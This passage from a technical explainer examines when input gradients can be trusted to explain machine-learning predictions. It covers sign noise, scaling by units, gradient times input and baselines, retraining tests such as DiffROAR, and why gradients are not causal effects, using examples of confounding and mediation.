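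The researchers also ranked all 142 features by mean gradient to see whether someone without this chemical knowledge could have discovered the substructures. Nine of the toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while aromatic nitrosamine came 81st. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had if they had taken the bottom five places.

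Epoxide, one of the toxic substructures, had a positive gradient in almost all the non-steroids that contained it. In almost all the steroids that contained it, the gradient was just below zero. (Steroids are a family of molecules that includes many hormones.) Chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, so the local gradients reflected a real exception, which averages would have hidden. A second substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have a weaker effect in steroids, which Baehrens and colleagues had not seen reported before. They took the slightly negative gradients for epoxide to mean no effect rather than a protective one, so they needed the size of the gradient to interpret its sign.

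The comparison covers only the fifteen features whose effects chemists had established, so it gives no error rate for the other 127. The features are counts, so the smallest possible change is to add or remove a whole substructure. Baehrens and colleagues inferred from the gradient signs that adding a toxic substructure would raise the prediction, but they did not test this by adding one and running the classifier again.

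### Noisy signs in deep networks

The Gaussian process classifier is a smooth function, but deep networks can be much rougher. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient can jump wherever two of them meet. Stacking layers can multiply the pieces very quickly. For x between 0 and 1, the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, with slopes of 2 and −2. Applying it to its own output gives two peaks and slopes of 4 and −4. After ten applications the function has 1,024 pieces with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, and the sign changes about every 0.001. Researchers speak of shattered gradients when even neighbouring inputs have almost unrelated gradients. A trained network need not be this extreme, but greater depth makes such behaviour possible.

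Raw gradient maps of image classifiers tend to look scattered and noisy. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* offers an explanation that treats the model's output as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Differentiation multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so a high-frequency wave with a small amplitude may determine the sign of the gradient even though it hardly affects the prediction.

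The sign can also depend on the random numbers used in training. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of an 18-layer network on photographs from ten classes. The copies started from different random weights, and all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each photograph, they averaged the logit gradients of the 30 networks and divided the size of this average map by the spread between the networks. The ratio averaged 0.59, so the spread was about 70% larger than the average map. For some photographs, such as one of a golf ball, the area highlighted by a single network hardly overlapped with the area highlighted by the average.

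Woerl and colleagues did not report how often signs differed. As a rough estimate, if every pixel had a ratio of 0.59 and its gradients followed a bell curve, about 28% of the networks would give a gradient with the opposite sign to the average gradient. Real pixels have different ratios, so some signs would be more stable than this and others close to random.

Two deeper networks had even lower ratios, while wider networks tended to have higher ones. Gradients still varied when all the networks started from the same weights, so the order of the training examples also contributed to the variation. The noise also affected Integrated Gradients, SHAP and other more elaborate methods. Part of the variation may come from using logits, whose gradients can differ even between networks with identical probabilities.

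Averaging the gradients of independently trained networks divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks. Under the same bell-curve assumption, fewer than one in a thousand averages over 30 networks would have the wrong sign. Averaging is useful for learning about the data, which is the aim of Woerl and colleagues. It can be misleading for explaining one particular network, because the sign of that network's gradient may be correct for that network even if most of the others have the opposite sign.

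### Averaging around one input

Another way to reduce noise in the gradient is to average a single network's gradients at many nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, a popular method, generates these inputs by adding random noise to the original. Averaging weakens rapid fluctuations, but the result then depends on how far from the original input the average extends.

In the single-peak example, the average slope of the logit between x = 1.5 and x = 1.5 + r is

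1 − r

The average gradient is positive for ranges r below 1, zero at r = 1 and negative for larger ranges. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that such a change of sign can happen with Integrated Gradients if one varies how far the average extends from the input toward the baseline. The average changes continuously as the range grows, so it must be zero at some range between one where it is positive and one where it is negative.

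If the analyst states the range r, the sign of the averaged gradient shows whether raising x by exactly r raises or lowers the prediction. The analyst can therefore set r to the size of change that matters in practice.

### Squared and absolute gradients

Averaging can also make an important input seem irrelevant. Around the peak at x = 2, the positive slopes on the left cancel the negative slopes on the right, so any average symmetric about the peak is zero. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents this, and the average squared slope from 1 to 3 is 1.33. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* recommends squared gradients for this reason, and offers it as an explanation for their better results in earlier experiments.

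Squaring discards the direction of the effect. It also counts noise as importance, because

average of the squares = square of the average + variance

An input whose slope alternates between 5 and −5 has an average squared slope of 25, although the slopes largely cancel when the input is raised by one unit. An input with a steady slope of 2 has an average squared slope of only 4, but raising it by one unit raises the output by 2. Squared gradients therefore give higher scores to inputs to which the model responds erratically. They also depend on the amount of added noise, and the paper proves that changing this amount can produce contradictory explanations.

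Taking absolute values before averaging has the same drawback. The two inputs then score 5 and 2, but they score 0 and 2 if one averages first. Because the order can reverse the ranking, a description of the method should state it. With a single gradient, as in the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, there is nothing to average, and the absolute value removes only the sign.

### Signs for DNA letters

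Some inputs cannot change one at a time. Models that take DNA sequences as input usually represent each position with four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. In this one-hot encoding, the number for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0. The four numbers always add up to 1, so raising only one of them produces an input that does not represent any DNA sequence.

This leaves the signs of the four gradient entries partly arbitrary. Suppose we add c·(A + C + G + T − 1) to the model's output, where A, C, G and T are the four input numbers at one position. This term is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four gradient entries increase by c. If c is large enough, they all become positive.

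Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the average of the four entries at each position:

corrected entry = entry − average of the four entries

The four numbers add up to 1, so they lie on a plane. The subtraction removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to that plane. The data constrain the model's behaviour only within the plane.

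The correction can reverse a sign. Suppose the entries are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for C, 0.4 for G and 0.2 for T. Their average is 0.5, so the corrected entries are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. If the sequence has a G at this position, the score there changes from 0.4 to −0.1. The negative sign means that increasing the share of G while reducing the other three letters equally would lower the output. The correction doesn't change the difference between any two entries, so the gradient still predicts a rise of 0.5 from replacing G with A.

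The corrected entries add up to zero, so if all four entries start with the same sign and are not all equal, at least one must change sign. Majdandzic and colleagues found that the largest corrections were at positions where the scores were all positive or all negative. In several types of network, between 5% and 15% of positions had a gradient that pointed more than 60 degrees away from the plane. On artificial sequences, where the researchers knew which patterns determined the class, the correction consistently brought the explanations closer to the truth, but it removes only this source of noise. Replacing a letter and running the model again needs no correction, because the changed input is still a valid sequence.

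### Checking or guaranteeing a sign

The simplest check is a finite difference. The analyst runs the model at x + h and x − h and compares both results with the original. If one step raises the output and the other lowers it, the sign holds for steps of that size. If both steps lower it, the input is at or near a peak. Repeating the check with several values of h shows roughly where the sign fails, but it can miss a narrow reversal between the tested values. Rounding errors make very small steps unreliable, especially when the probability is close to 1, so comparing logits is safer.

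Guaranteeing the sign of a gradient over a range requires bounds on the derivative across that whole range. In the single-peak example, the slope is 4 − 2x, which lies between 0.4 and 2 for every x from 1 to 1.8, so it is positive throughout. For large networks, such bounds tend to be loose and may include both positive and negative values even where the true slope never changes sign.

The sign-only method in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* replaces each number in the chain rule with +, 0, − or ? (undetermined). Multiplying signs causes no ambiguity, but adding + and − gives ?, because the result depends on their sizes. In one of the paper's examples, a program totals the orders for a product. The customer has bought three units and returned three, so the derivative of the total with respect to the price is 3 − 3 = 0. The sign method has only a + and a − to add, so it returns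 ?.

A definite + or − from this method also holds for any other input that takes the same route through the program and gives all the local derivatives the same signs. For a network with only non-negative weights, the method never returns −, which agrees with the argument about paths. In an ordinary network, almost every addition combines positive and negative terms, so the method would return ? in most cases.

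### How often the predicted sign is right

Multiplying each entry of a gradient by the change in its input and adding the results gives the first-order term, a prediction of how a finite change affects the output. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perturbation Magnitude*, measured how often this term has the right sign. They used a score for how well a video's pictures, sound and text description match, calculated as a smooth function of three similarities between them. They blurred the pictures or added noise to the sound in collections of 878, 980 and 1,861 videos, and compared the predicted change in the score with the actual change.

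The gradient predicted the correct sign for 91% to 99.7% of the videos across 21 combinations of collection, type of damage and strength. At the strongest settings, it was right for about 99% of the blurred videos and 91% to 94% of those with added noise. The noise moved the similarities about two to four times as far as the blur did, so the curvature of the score mattered more. In the collection of 878 videos, always guessing the more common sign would have been right for only 54% of the blurred videos and 76% of the noisy ones.

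These predictions used the change that Luo and colleagues had observed in the three similarities. When they instead used the average change in other videos, the predicted sign was right for only 48% to 60% of the blurred videos, close to chance. For the strongest sound noise in the collection of 878 videos, the predicted sign was right 76% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common sign. The gradient predicted the response well only when they knew how the inputs had changed. The score has just three inputs and a simple formula, so a deep network's response to its raw inputs may be much harder to predict.

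Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested gradients with respect to the internal states of language models. They used a gradient to predict whether inserting part of the difference between two prompts' internal states would make a target answer more or less likely. The predicted sign was right in 73 of 82 cases (89%). They ran this analysis after a planned test of the average effect had failed, so the figure needs confirmation on new data. They also note that a derivative does not guarantee the sign of the change produced by a finite step.

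The first-order term did poorly in another experiment by Hu and colleagues. They reworded multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and 193 of 2,394 rewordings led to a wrong answer. They used the gradient at a layer halfway through the network to estimate how much each rewording would reduce the right answer's lead. The estimated reduction almost never exceeded the lead, so taken literally it predicted almost none of the errors. The original lead predicted errors better than this estimate did. In a separate test, averaging gradients along the path of a finite change described its effect better than the gradient at a single point did.

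### Agreement between methods

Analysts often compare the signs from several explanation methods, hoping that agreement makes the signs more trustworthy. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods, and 19 counted a mismatch in the signs of top features as a disagreement. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

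To measure this, Krishna and colleagues take the k features with the largest scores from each method. Sign agreement is the number of features that appear in both lists with the same sign, divided by k. It can therefore be low because the lists contain different features, even if the methods never assign opposite signs to the same feature.

KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values, and LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. For image classification, sign agreement between the two methods was 0.922, and the share of features common to both lists was 0.954. Dividing 0.922 by 0.954 suggests that about 97% of the shared features had the same sign. These features were whole regions of an image, and both methods work by altering the input, so the result doesn't show how well either would agree with a gradient.

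On a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly on all six of the researchers' measures, including sign agreement. Some sign conflicts between the plain gradient and gradient times input are unavoidable, because multiplying a slope by a negative input reverses its sign. Analysts often rescale features to have a mean of zero, which makes many of the values negative.

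Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if they explain the same quantity and share a baseline, a path and a way of altering the input. In the single-peak example at x = 1.5, the gradient and the contribution of x have opposite signs, and both are correct. The gradient of the logit is +1, because a slight increase in x raises the logit. With a baseline of x = 2, the contribution is −0.25, because the logit is lower at 1.5 than at the peak.

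## Does a larger gradient mean a more important input?

A gradient gives the change in the prediction per unit of the input, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose a lender's model computes the logit of repayment from a customer's yearly income in dollars and number of missed payments:

z = 0.00004·income − 0.5·missed

The gradient for missed payments is 12,500 times as large as the one for income. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars, its coefficient becomes 0.04, a thousand times larger. In units of 100,000 dollars it becomes 4, and income's gradient is eight times as large as the one for missed payments. Each customer's prediction is the same in all three versions. Changing the unit multiplies the gradient by a positive number, so the sign stays the same.

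The pixels of an image share one scale, so this problem hardly affects them. Tables of customer or patient data mix dollars, years and counts, so a ranking of inputs by raw gradient partly reflects the units chosen for each column.

### Scaling by the standard deviation

The usual remedy is to multiply each slope by the standard deviation sⱼ of its input, which measures how widely the input varies in a dataset:

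scaled gradient = sⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

The scaled logit gradient for income is 1.2 whether income is measured in dollars, with a standard deviation of 30,000, or in thousands of dollars, with a standard deviation of 30. Analysts often standardise the inputs before training, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The network's gradients are then already slopes per standard deviation, so multiplying them by sⱼ would scale them by the standard deviation twice.

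Scaled gradients don't depend on the unit, but they do depend on the population. In the exam model, the logit gradient is 1.5 per hour of study and 0.4 per hour of sleep. If study time has a standard deviation of two hours and sleep has one of one hour, the scaled values are 3.0 and 0.4. At a boarding school where the standard deviation of study time is only 0.2 hours, they are 0.3 and 0.4, so sleep ranks first even though the model and each student's prediction are the same. The spread is relevant when the analyst wants to know which input accounts for the differences between students, but not when the question is how the model responds to one student's inputs.

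The scaling also treats one standard deviation as a typical change, which is a poor assumption for rare conditions. If 1% of patients have a disease, the yes/no input for it has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A logit slope of 3 then becomes a scaled value of 0.3, even though having the disease adds 3 to the logit.

Reading the scaled gradient as the effect of such a change also assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole step, which is false under a sigmoid. It also assumes that the input can change while the others stay fixed. Suppose a dataset lists the same income twice, in dollars and in euros at a fixed exchange rate. A model can divide the effect of income between the two columns in any proportion without changing its prediction for any real customer, so the sizes of the two gradients are arbitrary, with or without scaling.

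### Multiplying by the value of the input

Gradient times input is another way to remove the unit. For a customer who earns 50,000 dollars, the product is 0.00004 × 50,000 = 2, and it is still 2 if the lender records income in thousands. The calculation needs no dataset, and the result is specific to this customer.

The product approximates a contribution measured from a baseline of zero. Extending the tangent at the input x back to the point where all inputs are zero gives

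f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

In a linear model, or a ReLU network whose layers have no constant terms, the gradient-times-input contributions add up exactly to the change in output from an all-zero input. In other models the sum can be far off. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as a running example. Both slopes there are 1, so gradient times input gives each input a contribution of 1. These add up to 2, but the output rises only from 0 to 1.

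Many scales have an arbitrary zero, which affects gradient times input. Suppose a logit rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius, or about 0.056 per degree Fahrenheit. At −5 °C, gradient times input is −0.5. At the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 23 °F, it is +1.28. The gradient is positive on both scales, but the product changes sign because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, show that the same thing can happen in any network. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w are its weights and b is a constant. If we add a fixed vector m to every input and replace b with b − w·m, the neuron computes

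w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Suppose we shift every input to a network by a constant m and adjust the first-layer bias to cancel the shift. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights, predictions and input gradients, but gradient times input changes by the gradient multiplied by m.

They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on a black background, with a network that was 98.3% accurate. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. The raw gradient maps were identical, but the maps of gradient times input differed. In the first version, black pixels have the value 0, so gradient times input gives them no credit. In the second, fully white pixels have the value 0, so the brightest parts of the digit get no credit.

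Someone could deliberately make gradient times input equal any chosen map ŝ for one particular image by adding m = ŝ/g − x to the inputs wherever the gradient g is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues constructed such a shift using a hand-drawn cat.

Methods with an explicit baseline avoid the problem if the baseline shifts along with the data, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted all pixels equally, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same map, because they defined black as the darkest pixel value after the shift. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead, the map changed, because they kept a uniform baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or claim that their result is the only correct one.

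Higgs and colleagues point out that standardising the inputs also moves the implied baseline. Zero then represents the average input, so gradient times input measures the contribution relative to an average case. If students study for five hours on average, a student who studies for three hours has a contribution of 1.5 × (3 − 5) = −3 from study, compared with +4.5 from a baseline of no study. The contribution is negative because the student studies less than average, even though more study would raise the prediction.

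### Contributions are not a direction

Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, give an example with the signs reversed. Their model is

f(x) = x₁ − x₂

and the input is (1, −1), so the prediction is 2. The gradient is (1, −1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the contribution of x₁ is 1 × 1 = 1 and that of x₂ is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The second input has a negative gradient because raising it lowers the prediction. Its contribution is positive because it is below the baseline.

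The contributions (1, 1) correctly divide the difference between 2 and 0, but moving the input along (1, 1) leaves the prediction at 2, because x₁ and x₂ rise equally and their effects cancel. Someone reading a heat map of these contributions could mistakenly expect that increasing both inputs would raise the prediction.

Hui and colleagues want an explanation that works as a direction, because a climate scientist may want to know which coordinated pattern in the ocean drives a forecast. They project the difference between the input and the baseline onto the explanation vector, and check whether the projection alone reproduces the change in the prediction. In the example, projecting onto the gradient reproduces the change exactly. Projecting onto the vector (1, 1) gives zero, because that vector is at right angles to the difference (1, −1), so none of the change is reproduced.

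The gradient's advantage as a direction also depends on units. If we rescale x₂ so that its values are ten times as large, its slope shrinks from −1 to −0.1. A step along the new gradient raises x₁ by 1 and lowers the rescaled x₂ by 0.1, which is only 0.01 on the original scale. The steepest direction therefore depends on how the analyst chooses to compare a change in one input with a change in another. The contributions remain 1 and 1 on either scale.

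For networks that forecast El Niño, Hui and colleagues propose a method that combines gradients from across the training data. It scored higher than the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP on the projection test, on stability between similar inputs and on spatial smoothness. They designed the method with these criteria in mind, so the scores are not independent evidence that it finds the important inputs. In a stronger test, they nudged the climate model that had produced the training data along the patterns the method found, and this could produce a strong El Niño ten months later or prevent one.

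### Retraining on the top-ranked pixels

The pixels of an image share a unit, so if their gradients fail to measure importance, differing units can't be the reason. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the assumption behind most gradient maps, that pixels with larger absolute gradients are more relevant to the prediction.

Their test, DiffROAR, starts by training a network and ranking the pixels of every image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. The researchers then make two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps the top k% of pixels in each image and sets the others to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom k%. They train a new network of the same design on each copy and compare the accuracies on test images altered in the same way:

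DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

The score is positive if larger gradients mark more informative pixels, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Training new networks avoids the problem that blanked-out images are unlike the original training data.

Shah and colleagues used four datasets: house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in ten broad classes (ImageNet-10). For each, they compared a network trained in the standard way with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training changes each training image slightly, within a set limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly.

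| Dataset | Network | Score, standard training | Score, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive and higher |
| Fashion MNIST | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

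For the two photograph datasets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. The paper reports similar results for three other network designs on photographs. With k at 20%, these networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training, and all scored about 15 after adversarial training. Allowing larger alterations during adversarial training raised the scores further.

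The arbitrary shifts that affect logit gradients don't explain the negative scores. Shah and colleagues repeated the test on the photographs with gradients of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities. The standard networks' scores were again negative for k below about 30%.

The paper is inconsistent about rankings that keep the sign of the gradient. According to the introduction to one appendix, signed gradients fail the test for both kinds of network. But in the detailed results in the same appendix, the adversarially trained networks have positive scores, and on Fashion MNIST the scores are positive at every k below 100%.

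Adversarial training doesn't help explain an existing network, because it produces a different network whose gradients describe its own predictions, not those of the original. The new network is also usually less accurate on unaltered images.

### What retraining can and cannot measure

DiffROAR measures how much information a new network can get from the selected pixels, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them. Shah and colleagues call this the main limitation. They assume that networks of the same design learn similar features, and cite experiments that support this, but a new network could learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

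Redundant pixels are another problem. If every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, any small set of pixels is enough to identify the class. Every ranking then scores zero, even if the original network used only one corner of the image.

The shape of the blanked area may also carry information. If the pixels with large gradients cover a shoe, removing them leaves a shoe-shaped hole, which a new network could learn to recognise. This would raise the network's accuracy when only the bottom-ranked pixels are kept, and lower the score. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the blanked pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but a hole filled with noise can still have a recognisable outline.

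The results are less consistent without retraining. Both kinds of two-layer network passed the test, but among the ResNets, only the adversarially trained ones did.

### Gradients in the empty half of an image

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant pixels were, so that they wouldn't have to rely on retraining alone. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern in every image.

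The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, where the gradient for one image also highlights places where the relevant features appear in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on images whose digit was always in the top block. The gradients then highlighted the digit and little of the null block.

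A simple model shows how leakage can arise. In a dataset with ten inputs, one of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are zero. The sum of the first five inputs always identifies the class. Its gradient is 1 for each of these five inputs and 0 for the other five, whichever input carries the signal. Shah and colleagues trained networks with one wide hidden layer on such data. The gradients of these networks could have varied from example to example, but the networks too weighted the first five inputs equally. The paper also proves that, for an infinitely wide network of this type, one of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin has this property. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the input that carried the signal.

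The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here. Raising any of the first five inputs would raise the sum, just as drawing part of a digit in the null block could change a BlockMNIST prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a user would think the highlighted null block is relevant to the current prediction.

In the model with ten inputs, gradient times input would solve the problem, because the four inputs without a signal are zero. The null block of a BlockMNIST image is not empty, and Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and two other methods also highlighted it in standard networks. Occlusion covers part of the image and records how the output changes. If covering parts of the null block changes the output, the block may influence the logit without being able to change the class, so the unchanged answers don't fully establish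 that it is irrelevant to the score.

Leakage also doesn't fully explain the results on photographs. If gradients are equally large wherever a relevant feature might appear, a ranking by gradient should be uninformative and score near zero, but the scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are negative. Leftover randomness from the initial weights is an unlikely additional cause, because Shah and colleagues found that gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

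### Different correct answers for the same system

Higgs and colleagues also built reference values for contributions in the Lorenz-63 system, the chaotic model with known equations. For gradient times input, they multiplied the true sensitivities to the system's three variables x, y and z by the present state. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, they averaged the true sensitivities along a path from a baseline.

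They compared these two references and the true sensitivities with seven explanation methods applied to the network, at 500 states of the system. The methods fell into three groups, each containing the reference built for it. The correlation between the plain-gradient group and the gradient-times-input group was almost zero (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring the signs raised it to at most 0.35, so even in this small system the size of a gradient was a poor guide to the size of its product with the input.

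The difference is clear near the centre of the system, where x and y are close to zero and a small change can send the system to the other side. The gradient there is largest for y, followed by x. Gradient times input is small for both variables because it multiplies their gradients by values close to zero. A forecaster can use the gradient to find which measurement needs the greatest precision. The small products are also correct as approximate contributions relative to a state in which all the variables are zero, although the system never visits that state.

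The choice of method still mattered within a group. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation correlated at 0.95 with gradient times input, but a third, which passes on only positive contributions, correlated at 0.68.

### What to report with a size

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report contributions, and most of it applies to gradients too. The first item covers the model, its training data and the exact output, such as a logit, a probability or a loss. The second covers whether the values shown are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped or smoothed, and what counts as one feature. A score for a whole word, for example, is not comparable with one for part of a word.

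The next three items on the checklist are the baseline, how the method treats an absent feature, and the path or sampling scheme. A plain gradient uses none of these, but anyone who reports gradient times input should state what zero means for each input. After these come the method's mathematical guarantees and any approximation, including sample sizes and random seeds.

The last three items concern evidence. Researchers should report a sanity check, such as giving the network random weights to see whether the explanation changes. They should also report one measure of how well the explanation reflects the model and one of how stable it is, and name the known failures that could affect their case. A sanity check alone is not enough, because plain gradients pass it but ranked pixels worse than chance in the photograph experiments.

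The checklist does not explicitly include the units of the inputs, although the size of a gradient cannot be interpreted without them. Authors should also state whether they standardised the inputs and, if so, which dataset supplied the means and standard deviations. Readers comparing probability gradients between cases need each case's predicted probability, because these gradients contain the factor p(1 − p).

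For the student in the exam model, it would be enough to report that the logit gradient is 1.5 per hour of study and 0.4 per hour of sleep, at three hours of study, seven hours of sleep and a predicted 57% chance of passing. Someone claiming that study matters more than sleep would also need to state which changes in the two are comparable, such as one hour of each or one standard deviation of each among a named group of students.

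## Does a positive gradient mean that raising the input would raise the outcome?

A positive gradient means that the model's output would rise if someone entered a slightly larger number for that input. It doesn't show that the real outcome would rise if someone changed what the number measures. A hospital model may predict a higher risk of death for patients on a higher dose of a drug because doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, even if the drug saves lives.

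### Editing, comparing and intervening

Someone who asks what an input does may want to know any of three things:

- **Editing:** how would the model's output change if one altered this input and left the others as they are?
- **Comparing:** how do predictions differ between cases in the data that have different values of this input?
- **Intervening:** how would the real outcome change if someone changed the thing itself?

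An input gradient describes only the effect of editing an input, and only for small edits. For the exam model, editing means entering four hours of study instead of three for the same student. Comparing means looking at students who study for four hours alongside students who study for three, though the two groups may also sleep different amounts. Intervening means getting a student to study for an extra hour and observing the exam result.

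*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an example in which raising the input raises the prediction but not the outcome. Suppose that each hour of study raises a student's grade. A teacher who knows only the grades can use a regression to estimate study time from them, and its slope will be positive. If the teacher then gives a student a few extra points, the estimate of study time rises, but the student has not studied any longer. The regression may still be as accurate as the data allow, because prediction works as well from effect to cause as from cause to effect.

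### Is an edit a causal intervention?

Researchers disagree about whether to call a gradient causal. The survey by Sarpong and Commey classes all gradient-based attributions as associational. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two normally match, but one can set some of the numbers by hand and leave the rest alone. This is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causality, who writes do(X = x) for setting a variable to x as opposed to observing that it equals x. For a set of inputs T, Janzing and colleagues derive

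E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, the other inputs)]

where the right-hand side averages the model's output over the usual joint distribution of the other inputs. The formula makes no reference to how the features cause one another outside the computer. A footnote in the paper adds that the output belongs to the system and is not a property of the external world.

The only causal knowledge this result uses is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as requiring a correctly specified causal graph and a model that approximates the conditional expectation of the outcome. The original paper requires neither, though both are necessary for drawing conclusions about the world.

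So the disagreement is largely about words. A gradient describes a causal effect on the model's output, but not necessarily on the outcome the model predicts. The survey blurs this distinction in its list of unsupported claims from published applied papers. One claim is that a feature caused a positive prediction, and another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Both are about the model, so anyone can check them by editing the input and rerunning the model. A third claim, that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, is about the world, so running the model cannot confirm it.

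### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of an input and the outcome. Let s be the severity of a patient's illness, with variance 1, and suppose that doctors treat sicker patients more heavily:

t = s + noise

where the noise also has variance 1 and is independent of s. Let the log-odds of death be

z = 3s − t

Each unit of treatment therefore lowers the log-odds by 1. Now suppose the hospital's records contain the treatment but not the severity. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the analyst observe z directly and fit a straight line to it. The slope is

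Cov(z, t) / Var(t) = (3·Cov(s, t) − Var(t)) / Var(t) = (3 − 2) / 2 = +0.5

A patient with one more unit of treatment is on average half a unit sicker. The extra severity raises the log-odds by 1.5 and the treatment lowers them by 1, for a net change of +0.5. The fitted model's gradient correctly describes the model, and no other straight line predicts z better from t. But anyone who read the gradient as the effect of treatment would wrongly conclude that treatment raises the risk of death.

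Data from more patients would only make the +0.5 estimate more precise. If all the variables are normally distributed, the recorded data would look exactly the same in a world where treatment really does harm and z = 0.5t + noise with variance 4.5, so no analysis of t and z alone can distinguish that world from the one in this example.

If the analyst includes severity as an input, the fit recovers 3s − t, and the gradient in t is −1, which is the true effect. The sign of an input's gradient can therefore depend on which other inputs the model has.

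### Mediation

Adding an input can also move the gradient away from the effect that someone wants to know. Suppose that each evening class a student attends, x, leads to one more practice paper, m, on average. The log-odds of passing the exam are

z = 2m − 0.5x

The −0.5 is the direct effect of a class, with the number of practice papers held fixed, and could reflect lost sleep. The class also leads to a practice paper, which adds 2, so the total effect is +1.5. Statisticians call m a mediator because part of the effect of x passes through it.

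An accurate model with both x and m as inputs has a gradient of −0.5 in x. A school that cancelled its evening classes because this gradient is negative would lower its pass rate. Leaving m out of the model would give a gradient of +1.5 in x, so the remedy here is to remove an input, whereas the remedy for confounding is to add one.

Zhao and Hastie found a reversal of this kind in data on 506 areas of Boston, where house prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. They assumed that nothing else in the data affects where an area lies, so they took this trend as the total effect of distance. They then trained a random forest on all the attributes and varied each area's distance while holding its other attributes fixed. The predicted price fell with distance, but substantially only for areas very close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay more for a central location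 if everything else is equal, but that everything else, such as the crime rate, is usually worse there.

If the analyst knows how x affects the other inputs, the gradient can be part of the calculation of a total effect. For a small change in input j,

total change in output per unit = ∂f/∂xⱼ + Σₖ ∂f/∂xₖ · (change in xₖ caused by a unit of xⱼ)

where k runs over the other inputs. For the evening classes, this gives −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5. Backpropagation supplies the slopes, but the caused changes have to come from a causal model. *Causal Dependence Plots* applies the same idea to changes of any size. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) passes an intervention through a causal model of the inputs and plots the resulting output of a black-box predictor. It also proves that a partial dependence plot, a standard graph of the average prediction as one input varies, shows only a direct effect. Both kinds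 of plot still describe the predictor's output, so a confounder that the predictor lacks would mislead them equally.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which acting on such a sign could have killed patients. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

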